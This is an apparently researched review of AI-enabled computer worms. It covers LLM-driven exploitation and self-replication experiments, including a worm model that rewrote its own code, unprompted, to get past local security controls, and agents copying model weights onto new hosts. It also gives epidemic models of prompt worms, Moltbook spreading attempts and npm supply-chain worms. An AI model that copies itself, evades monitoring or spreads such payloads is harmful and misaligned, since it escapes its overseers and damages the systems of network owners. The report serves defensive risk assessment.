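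| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | – |
| Hosts exploited, with full administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Hosts running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

According to the paper, the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

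The model was a freely available one from 2025, small enough to run on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Guan and colleagues argue that small models, which earlier studies had dismissed as too weak for such work, make adequate decisions but lack information. They therefore built a program around the model that divided each attack into stages, kept notes, and provided reference material when the model needed it. The results are for the model and this program together, and the same model might do much worse with ordinary tools.

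The worm gained administrator control in only 44% of attempts. In about two thirds of the failures, it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. In another quarter, it identified the right kind of weakness but couldn't locate it. The worm made up for these failures by trying again, often from a different infected machine. If each attempt independently had a 44% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success about 69% of the time, and four would do so about 90% of the time.

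Averaged across hosts, the worm's attacks succeeded 55% of the time on general weaknesses, such as bad settings and poor passwords, and 52% of the time on documented software flaws. This is the study's best evidence that patching known flaws would not be enough, because many of the general weaknesses have no patch.

The researchers also set up three extra hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. It read public information about the flaws rather than discovering them itself, and for two of the three that information included instructions for exploiting them. The result matters mainly because an adaptive worm could start using a new flaw within days of its publication, whereas WannaCry struck about two months after the update for its flaw came out.

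### What the infection rate leaves out

The 62% figure comes from a test network where every machine was vulnerable and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence, so it is not a forecast for a real company. If only one machine in five had a usable weakness and the worm infected 62% of those, it would reach about 12% of the network. It would also waste time on the other machines, and its failed attempts might alert somebody.

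The worm was also slow, infecting about three hosts a day. The total grew in a roughly straight line, then levelled off as only the difficult hosts remained. Unlike with Slammer, a security team that noticed the worm on its first day would probably have time to respond.

Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out encryption, polymorphic code and anything else that would make the worm harder to detect or remove, so it was weaker than it could have been. Coding mistakes caused most of the failed attacks, and the researchers expect newer models to make fewer of them. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" for people developing countermeasures.

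The worm sometimes varied without any polymorphic code. Several times, its model rewrote part of the worm's program after an attack or copying attempt failed, although nobody had told it to. Some of these changes got around local security controls. A signature taken from the original program might miss a changed copy. The researchers could not rely on logs from infected machines, so they checked each host directly. They kept their containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

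### Computing power from infected machines

A language model needs far more computing power than a conventional worm, and most office computers can't run a capable model. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to share models among infected machines. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Infected machines without a GPU send requests to that copy and act on its responses. If one GPU machine goes offline, the others take over its requests.

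Victims pay for the hardware and electricity, so each new infection costs the attacker almost nothing. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many machines with a fixed attack and paying skilled people to analyze a few valuable ones. An adaptive worm could analyze every machine it reaches, including those not valuable enough to justify paying a skilled person.

This design also bypasses the safeguards of companies that sell access to models. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, which depended on Gemini, the worm has no provider that could refuse its requests, limit their number or report suspicious use. However, the downloaded model may retain its developer's training to refuse harmful requests.

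In the main experiment, the model ran throughout on a shared pool of the researchers' own hardware, so the experiment did not show a worm running its model on machines it had seized. The researchers used the pool because only five of the 33 hosts were designated as GPU machines and they had just 30 real GPUs for all their parallel runs. When the worm took over a GPU host, it launched more copies of its program, but these copies also used the shared pool.

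The researchers tested the missing step separately on machines with real GPUs. The worm installed a working model and launched a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. They argue that failures at this step would not have reduced the number of infections, because a new copy can use a GPU that the worm seized earlier, but they accept that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with only one GPU machine. The two results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but no single run demonstrated one from start to finish.

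Guan and colleagues also write that disabling any subset of infected hosts would not neutralise the worm. That is too strong, because the subset could include every machine that runs the model, which would leave the remaining copies unable to plan. A company with a few GPU machines could inspect or disconnect those first, and network segmentation could stop other machines from reaching them. Doing this would be much harder in a data centre where thousands of machines have GPUs.

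### Models that copy their own weights

In Guan and colleagues' experiment, purpose-built tools did much of the copying. Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself with only ordinary software. In 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They gave the agent direct access to a target, so it didn't have to hack in. It copied itself in 70% of trials.

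Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the two. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told an agent to break into a server, find a login, and install a working copy of a model with the program and instructions that made it an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. These were the results for the first target:

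| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5's | 81% | 73% |
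| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5's | 33% | 15% |

The agent with the highest figure did not replicate itself. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so agents using them had no access to their own weights and installed the largest Qwen model instead. Air and colleagues treat these results as an upper estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up. The rate for Claude Opus rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart, which suggests the estimate could soon become relevant.

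Refusals made a large difference for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. An attacker running a model on their own hardware could start it again after a refusal, so the success rate excluding runs with refusals is probably the better guide for open-weight models. Repeated requests to a model behind a company's service might attract attention.

Palisade's models broke in far more often than they finished copying themselves. The newer 35-billion-weight Qwen model gained full control of the target in 81% of runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Guan and colleagues found the reverse: 44% of their worm's attacks succeeded, and it copied itself to 88% of the hosts it had exploited. Their worm faced a more varied set of targets and had special tools for copying itself. The 88% also counts only copies of the worm's program, which is much smaller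 than the model. An attacker could therefore overcome some of the difficulty Palisade's agents had with copying by writing better tools, without waiting for a better model.

### Chains of copies

A model that can copy itself might still produce copies that cannot do the same. Air and colleagues tested this by starting the largest Qwen model from a copy that an agent had made, then giving it a new target with a different weakness. Its success rate was 19% at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets also changed, so the drop does not prove that the copies were getting worse. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 independent attempts to produce one new copy on average, so R would exceed 1 only if each copy could make more attempts than that.

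In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed itself there and started the new copy. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

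This is good evidence that such a chain can happen, but we can infer little from it about how often one would. The researchers had arranged for each machine to lead to the next, so the model never had to search the internet for a victim. Every target was a simple web application with no defences and one weakness that was easy to exploit. All the target machines also had a data-centre GPU that could run the model, which few machines on the internet have.

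Another objection is that people would notice the transfer. The 27-billion-weight model occupies about 54 gigabytes and takes more than an hour to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A small company would have good reason to investigate a transfer that large, but it would stand out less in a data centre, where engineers routinely move models. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public library of models instead of copying them from the first machine. Defenders would therefore need to watch for unexpected model downloads as well as large transfers between their own machines.

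An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that, in the near term, a model roaming the internet was less likely than attackers using agents "to accelerate familiar attack chains". That seems right for now, because an attacker who already has a foothold can often do more with a small program and a remote model than with a model that has to move its own weights.

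These experiments also measure what a model can do when someone tells it to spread, not whether it would try to spread on its own. A person who releases a worm supplies that instruction, so the ability is what matters for deliberate attacks. Air and colleagues report that AI companies now give this ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

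### Television boxes and other cheap devices

A worm that needs a data-centre GPU can run on only a small part of the internet. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers examined whether smaller models could use ordinary household devices instead. They concluded that such a replicator might be only months away, though it would probably be slow (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Household devices are numerous, and the researchers describe them as "cheap and typically poorly defended" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*).

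To test whether the hardware was good enough, they first bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. They divided a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 among the boxes because no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. If planning and carrying out an attack took 20,000 tokens, the boxes would need about 14 hours. A worm that occupied 15 boxes would also have to take control of 15 more to copy itself, although a smaller model would need fewer.

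The researchers also tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types they tried. Conventional malware usually works only on the systems it was written for, so this ability could give a worm many more possible hosts. Replication requires other steps too, and models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

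Successive copies of a model might improve by learning from earlier ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes recorded what had worked on real equipment, so later copies could avoid earlier mistakes. By contrast, drift usually weakens a text payload as agents retell it.

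To test the whole process, Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other computers, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The models small enough for cheap devices could not complete the process. GLM-5.2 could not have run on a single television box, since it is larger than the model that needed 15 of them.

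Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, said on X that the test was "engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Ordering the programs to spread is fair if the concern is a worm that somebody releases on purpose. The missing login is a more serious limitation, because getting past one is often the hardest part of an attack. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that omitting logins made their results an upper bound, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

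Saxton's own small test illustrates how unreliable the smallest models still are. He put a model with 1 billion weights on the cheap computer that controls devices in his house and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It followed his rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A worm that made this kind of mistake would waste time attacking machines that did not exist.

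Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, a worm on household devices would have to get past real logins and run on cheap, slow hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double. At one doubling every three days, a single infection would take about a month to reach 1,000 devices. The worm would still be hard to remove, because it would have no central server to shut down and many owners would not know that their television was running a language model.

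## How fast and how far would an infection spread?

Zhou and Freeman estimate that infections would take days to double, but their estimate covers only one kind of worm on cheap household devices. A simple epidemic model applies more generally. Its inputs are how many other agents an infected agent meets, how often a meeting passes on the infection, and how quickly people clean infected agents. With AgentWorm's laboratory success rate and an assumed number of meetings, the model predicts that nearly all of a 40,000-agent network would be infected within about ten rounds of contact. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of meetings. The same worm would die out if agents met fewer others and their owners cleaned them quickly.

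### The basic model

Suppose each infected agent meets k others per cycle and infects each with probability p. At first almost every agent it meets is clean, so it causes kp new infections per cycle. If k is 5 and p is 0.63, AgentWorm's overall success rate, kp is 3.15. One infected agent then becomes 4.15 on average after one cycle, 17 after two and nearly 300 after four, counting the original.

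Now suppose owners clean a share g of the infected agents at the end of each cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. Each cycle then multiplies the number of infected agents by (1 + kp)(1 − g). The infection grows if this is more than 1, which rearranges to

kp > g/(1 − g)

An infection keeps spreading only if kp exceeds the epidemic threshold, which is 0.053 if owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle and 1 if they clean 50%.

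The reproduction number R counts every infection an agent causes before somebody cleans it, so it also depends on how long infections last. If an infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned each cycle, it stays infected for an average of 19 further cycles, and R is 3.15 × 19, or about 60. If the chance is 50%, the agent stays infected for an average of one further cycle, and R is 3.15.

Growth slows as infected agents increasingly meet others that already have the infection. To find where it stops, Zhang and colleagues turn the changes per cycle into continuous rates, b for infection and c for cleaning:

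b = ln(1 + kp) and c = −ln(1 − g)

When a share i of all agents is infected, only 1 − i of the meetings reach a clean agent. Each infected agent therefore causes new infections at the rate b(1 − i), while owners clean it at the rate c. The two balance when

i = 1 − c/b

For k = 5, p = 0.63 and g = 0.05, b is 1.423 and c is 0.051, so about 96% of agents are infected at equilibrium. If g is 0.5, c rises to 0.693 and the share falls to 51%. The formula gives these results for other numbers of contacts, with p still at 0.63:

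| Peers met per cycle (k) | Infected share, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected share, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 (dies out) |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |

With one peer per cycle and 50% cleaning, kp is 0.63, which is below the threshold of 1. Each cycle multiplies the number of infections by 1.63 × 0.5, or about 0.82, so an outbreak of 100 infected agents would shrink to one after about 23 cycles.

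At the 51% equilibrium, about half the agents are infected at any moment, but the infected group keeps changing, and nearly all agents catch the worm eventually. The 51% figure also assumes that clean-up is spread evenly over each cycle. If owners instead cleaned half the infected agents together at the end of each cycle, the share infected would swing between about 89% just before clean-up and 45% just after.

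### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues applied this model to the 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, assuming five contacts per cycle. With 5% cleaning, the infected share settled at 95% to 97%, whichever of their five language models the agents ran. When all the agents ran MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model, the infected share came close to that level in seven or eight cycles. With 50% cleaning, it settled between 37% and 58%. At the overall success rate, 5% cleaning leaves about 38,600 agents infected and 50% cleaning leaves about 20,500.

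Solving Zhang and colleagues' threshold for g gives kp/(1 + kp), or 3.15/4.15, so the infection dies out if owners clean more than 76% of infected agents per cycle. This contradicts their conclusion that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent a compromise on this scale. Whether owners could clean that many depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection does not specify. Finding three quarters of all infections would be very hard within a minute but might be routine within a month. Without a cycle length, the projection also cannot show how fast the infection would spread in hours or days.

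The paper also states that any value of kp above 1 guarantees an outbreak, but an infection that starts with one agent can still die out by chance. Suppose each infected agent meets two others before its owner cleans it, and infects each with probability 0.63. R is then 1.26, but about a third of infections that start with one agent would die out after a few infections.

The assumption that cleaned agents can be reinfected is reasonable if owners only restore the old files. If owners also fix whatever let the worm in, the worm eventually runs out of agents to infect, but with five contacts and 50% cleaning, most agents would have been infected once by then.

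### Local contacts

In the model, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White made much the same assumption in 1991 in one of the first mathematical models of computer viruses. Their result depends on what can be called the spreading ratio, which is the rate at which a virus crosses one link between two machines divided by the rate at which people clean infected machines. A virus in their model dies out if this ratio is below 1/k, where k is the average number of links per machine, as Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008) explain in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*. AgentWorm's threshold reduces to the same rule when cycles are short enough for p and g to be small.

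The IBM group then checked its models against virus incidents on several hundred thousand PCs over six years. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had turned up in a real incident. The successful ones took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common reached only a small percentage of computers. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), one reason was that many viruses were below the threshold.

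People also mostly swapped disks and programs within small circles. An infected machine's regular contacts soon have the virus too, so only machines at the edge of the outbreak can infect anyone new. White and colleagues found that growth could then be roughly linear. In an extreme case, 40,000 agents form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours. The infected stretch can grow by at most two agents per cycle, so the worm would need about 20,000 cycles to reach all of them, compared with about ten when agents mix freely.

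### Hubs

Some networks have a few hubs, members with far more links than the rest. Hubs are more likely to catch an infection and then pass it to more members. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks where the number of links per member varies so widely that there is no typical value. They found that the threshold disappears in very large networks of this kind, so an infection can persist however slowly it spreads.

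However, an infection that spreads slowly also stays rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulated networks had an average of six links per member, so Kephart and White's rule would put the threshold at a spreading ratio of 1/6, or about 0.17. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula gives about 7% of members infected at a ratio of 0.1, and only about 0.25% at a ratio of 0.05.

This could explain why, in their data on 814 real viruses, families of viruses survived for an average of 6 to 14 months while infecting very few computers, even though antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks. They also noted that no virus had been seen to grow exponentially in the wild. Their data ended in March 2000, however, and the Slammer worm's ten-minute spread in 2003 showed that such growth is possible.

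Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that a network with hubs can still have an epidemic threshold if its members form tight clusters, as parts of the internet do. A company's agents may well be clustered too, since those on one project talk mainly to each other.

### One threshold for any network

In 2003, Wang and colleagues found a rule that covers all these network shapes, and Chakrabarti and colleagues later developed it further. An infection dies out if the spreading ratio is below 1 divided by the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast something can multiply along the links.

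Suppose a planner agent has nine workers that talk only to the planner. Each of the ten agents starts with the number 1, and at every step its number becomes the sum of its neighbours' previous numbers. The total goes from 10 to 18, 90, 162 and 810. It grows ninefold every two steps, or threefold per step on average, so the largest eigenvalue is 3. The growth over two steps is ninefold because the planner can infect nine workers, but each worker can infect only the planner.

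The average agent in this star has just 1.8 links, so Kephart and White's rule puts the threshold at 1/1.8, or 0.56. The eigenvalue rule puts it at 1/3. A worm with a spreading ratio of 0.4 would die out under the first rule but persist under the second. With only ten agents, such a weak infection would probably die out by chance soon, but the gap between the two thresholds widens as the star grows. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a star with 10,000 outer members. Its members averaged about two links, its largest eigenvalue was 100, and the infection died out or persisted as the eigenvalue rule predicted.

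The average number of links per address is a fair guide to the threshold in some real organisations but not in others. In the email network of a large research institution, with 1,049 addresses, the average was about 71, close to the largest eigenvalue of 83. In a network of 33,696 addresses built from Enron's email, the average was 21 and the largest eigenvalue was 118, so using the average would have put the threshold more than five times too high.

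An agent's number of links is also an imperfect guide to whether to protect it first. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the example of two close-knit groups joined by a single go-between. The go-between has fewer links than any group member, but protecting it alone lowers the eigenvalue about twice as much as protecting one group member. Both reductions were below 1%.

A forum can turn every agent into a hub. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that in a simulated stock market where every agent reads every post, every agent is in contact with all the others. A tenfold increase in the forum's size cancels the benefit of making each agent ten times harder to infect. The paper estimates that a forum of more than ten agents would be past the threshold even if they all ran the most resistant model considered.

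That holds only while agents read everything. If each of 1,000 agents writes one post a day and reads 20, the average post has 20 readers rather than 999. Adding more agents would not raise that average, although a few popular posts could still reach many agents.

### Weaknesses in the projection

The weakest part of AgentWorm's projection is its assumption of five peers per cycle. Zhang and colleagues call that number conservative, but they did not base it on a count of whom OpenClaw agents talk to. Many people run an agent for themselves and may never connect it to anyone else's. If the 40,000 agents belonged to 4,000 separate groups of ten, an infection that started in one group could reach at most ten agents.

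The infection probability came from private exchanges, in which an infected agent could make up to three attempts of eight turns each, so five contacts could take 120 turns per cycle. The first attempt alone succeeded 46% of the time on average across the five models. Using that rate in the spread model barely changes the result at 5% cleaning and lowers the infected share from 51% to 42% at 50% cleaning. The repeated attempts therefore matter less than the private setting. In a busy channel, the chance of infection per contact could be much lower than 46%.

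The projection also treats every copy of the payload as equally strong, though reworded copies weaken as they travel. Many of the 40,000 agents would be six or more hops from the first infection, but the relay tests stopped at five hops.

Finally, owners in the model clean at a constant rate from the first cycle. Real owners would probably do almost nothing until somebody noticed the worm, and then respond all at once. The early spread could therefore be faster than in the model and the later spread much slower, but the worm might already be widespread by the time owners respond.

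### What simulated networks show

The rule in *Mind Viruses* is that an infection grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This is equivalent to AgentWorm's threshold, but looks stricter because it counts all the contacts an agent has while infected, not contacts per cycle. With p at 0.63, the *Mind Viruses* rule requires about 1.6 contacts in total. At 5% cleaning, AgentWorm's threshold is 0.084 contacts per cycle, or about 1.6 over 19 cycles.

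The two studies reach different conclusions because they tested different kinds of contact. On the simulated social network that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, the original posts infected some readers, but those readers' own posts infected nobody. With a second-hop probability close to zero, an infection would not keep spreading at any realistic number of contacts. AgentWorm's 63% applies to a long private conversation, so it would be wrong to use it for a public forum.

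*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closer to measuring a whole outbreak. As well as testing smaller groups, it simulated three networks of 30 people whose assistants only read and wrote files. Starting from three infected files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, although this estimate rests on few cases. That is far below the R of about 60 implied by AgentWorm's projection at 5% cleaning, even though the simulation included no cleaning.

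The infection spread roughly linearly, reaching about one new assistant every two time steps. The main limit was how often assistants encountered the attack. A clean assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal at least 69% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected.

Spread was also very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it. Even if owners cleaned every agent, the infection could return when somebody opened an old document. AgentWorm's model does not include such files.

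### What defenders could measure

Alarming forecasts have failed before when they ignored how common the infection was. Early in 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of PCs on 6 March. White and colleagues had data showing that the virus was rare, and estimated that it would disable about as many hard disks that day as ordinary hardware faults would. Verified cases of damage were hard to find.

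Researchers still need three measurements from agent networks. The most useful is how many different agents each agent contacts in a day. Message and file logs already contain this information, and they would show hubs and separate groups as well as the average. The second is the probability that one ordinary contact passes on an infection, measured in busy channels and over more than five hops. Recording how often agents encounter a payload separately from how often they adopt it would help, because the remedies differ. The third is how long an infection lasts before somebody removes it, including any copies in shared files.

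Some researchers have begun to fit models to observed spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) estimated infection and recovery rates from attacks on teams of five agents over five rounds, with each team arranged as a star, a chain or a fully connected group. These tests were too small and short to show how a large network behaves, but the same method would work on longer records.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that each deployment needs its own estimate of R, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure shift the threshold. For example, if all of a company's agents run the same model, a payload that works on one will probably work on most of them.

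Suppose a company's logs show that each agent contacts two new peers a day, and its tests with a harmless marker show that 10% of contacts pass the marker on. If staff take three days on average to find and clean an infected agent, R is 2 × 3 × 0.1, or 0.6, and an outbreak dies out. If they take ten days, R is 2 and the outbreak grows.

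## What has happened outside the laboratory, and how much damage could follow?

Worms have already spread through infrastructure that developers share with their AI agents. The clearest case is Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025 on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. It spreads by stealing developers' credentials for publishing packages. Shai-Hulud doesn't need an agent to follow its instructions, and there is less evidence about worms that do. A search of archived posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, found attempts but no lasting spread, and the best-known self-copying prompts are researchers' demonstrations. The closest precedents for the possible damage are two conventional worms from 2017, which cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion.

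### Shai-Hulud

To publish a package on npm, a developer logs in, often with an access token that software can use on the developer's behalf. Shai-Hulud finds these tokens and uses them:

1. Somebody installs an infected package, and the worm runs as part of the installation.
2. The worm searches the machine for credentials, including tokens for npm, cloud services and the code-hosting site GitHub.
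3. It logs in to npm as the developer and publishes infected versions of that developer's packages.
4. Other people install those versions, and the cycle repeats.

The third step makes the malware a worm. NCSC's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, describes this step as automated. npm accepts the new versions because the login is genuine, and none of the steps requires a language model.

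The security company Socket disclosed the worm on 15 September 2025. Eight days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported over 500 compromised packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Some of them came from the security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). In November, an evolved version compromised almost 500 packages, according to *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) from New Zealand's NCSC.

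Most machines that a package worm infects can't pass it on, because their owners don't publish packages, but the worm can still spread. If 2,000 machines install an infected package before anyone removes it, and one in 500 holds a token for publishing another equally popular package, the worm gains four new packages to spread from. R is then 4 if we count packages, even though 99.8% of the infected machines infect no others.

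Deleting the infected packages may not end the infection either. Responders at the security company Sygnia worked on cases where a company had published infected packages to its customers and also used them itself. Restoring a rebuilt system could then bring the worm back, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). AgentWorm's spread model assumes this kind of reinfection. Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole release process from trusted sources.

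### The 2026 waves

Attacks of this kind went from novel to ordinary during 2026, as Trent argued in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026). Details of the 2026 attacks are less certain than those of the 2025 attacks because they come from news reports and blogs rather than official alerts.

Two reports from 5 August disagree about how many npm packages the ChainDrop worm affected. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than 400. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* used a count of over 1,300 from the security company Aikido. The worm may have spread between the two counts, or the counts may have used different methods.

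The two billion monthly installs measure how popular the packages normally are, not how many machines the worm infected. They average about 2.8 million an hour. If the infected versions stayed available for three hours and 1% of installs fetched one, that would be about 83,000 installs, many of them by automated systems installing the same package repeatedly.

In September, Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new package releases after a 111-day absence. The payload got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it (Woollacott, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, 2026). An attacker has little reason to build a polymorphic worm if an old copy still gets past scanning.

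The wave most closely connected to AI agents came on 8 October, when attackers compromised the official package of the company Tensorlake. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm looked for cloud credentials and configuration files belonging to Anthropic's Claude. Such files can contain an agent's keys and settings. The worm therefore targeted agents for theft, but it did not spread by giving them instructions. A coding agent that installs packages on its own could also become a host.

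The Tensorlake worm also undermined two common defences. It produced valid provenance certificates for its packages, so checking where a package came from would not have exposed it. It also deleted the user's files if somebody revoked the stolen GitHub tokens. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) also reports this trigger. Responders normally revoke stolen credentials before cleaning the machine. Here they would have to remove the worm first, which leaves the attacker with working tokens for longer.

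### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook gave text worms a large, open place to spread, with tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose payloads had failed on their private copy of the site, also searched an archive of real posts up to 18 March 2026. They narrowed it down in stages:

| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Whole archive | 1.4 million |
| After removing a spam campaign about one token | 0.7 million |
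| Containing keywords linked to spreading or to changing an agent's instructions | About 35,000 |
| Judged by a language model to be attempts to spread something | About 2,000, from about 400 authors |

They then looked for other posts that shared links, unusual names, ten-word sequences or general meaning with these 2,000. Several clusters looked like outbreaks at first, but in each one a single agent or a small group had written most of the posts.

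The most prominent attempt was a request for agents to post in a particular section of the site, remember the request and repeat it in future posts. Seven accounts, which posted at matching intervals and were probably controlled by one person, produced the great majority of the posts. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the request had spread one hop at most.

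A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. Its posts encouraged agents to install a package that replaced their standing instructions and memory with religious text. Other agents kept posting about it for a short while after the main account slowed down. But the religion had become popular among people, who may have introduced their own agents to it. Agents other than the main one wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the installation instruction.

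Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that there was probably no successful mind virus on Moltbook, though they describe their analysis as rough. Their keyword search would catch open requests to spread, but could miss a payload whose wording had become milder. Public posts also don't show what agents saved in their files. These gaps could hide a small infection more easily than a large one, because an outbreak that passed through many generations of posts would have left similar posts by many unconnected authors, which is the pattern the researchers were looking for.

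### Thirty-six promptware cases

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, whose four authors include the security specialist Bruce Schneier, covers a wider range of systems. "Promptware" is its term for prompts that work like malware. The paper lists 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which of seven stages each attack reached. One stage is lateral movement, the spread from the first point of infection to another agent, user, application or system.

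Lateral movement occurred in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 since then. The term is much broader than a worm's hop. In four of these 11 cases, the attack used an agent's permissions to reach something else, such as another application on the same device. Three more crossed between connected applications or software projects. Only four were designed to copy themselves: the research demonstrations Morris II, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper, and ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT through emails and files.

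The paper records the stages of each attack but not the number of victims, so it can't show how common such attacks are. The rise from zero to eight doesn't measure the growth of real attacks either, because the authors selected prominent cases and researchers have probably been looking harder each year. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that reached four or more stages: at least 21 in one place, at least 15 in another, and 22 in its list of cases.

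An attack can do harm without spreading. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. The paper calls this the first real financial loss from promptware.

Seven of the 21 most recent cases targeted AI coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to sensitive credentials. Shai-Hulud searches for the same credentials. An injected instruction that reached a coding assistant with publishing rights could therefore start a package worm, which could then spread without agents.

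### What past worms cost

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimated the damage from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya, which Russia released in June 2017 mainly against Ukraine, at about $10 billion.

The NotPetya figure depends mostly on one academic study, which added $1.8 billion of losses at eight firms to $7.3 billion of lost revenue among companies further down their supply chains. The total could be too high because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because the study left out Ukrainian companies, even though Ukraine had three quarters of the infections. A rougher method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost, gives about $2.6 billion.

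The WannaCry figure is even less reliable. Halstead and Righetti reached $1 billion by scaling up an estimate of losses at English hospitals, and they have little confidence in the result. If each WannaCry infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion.

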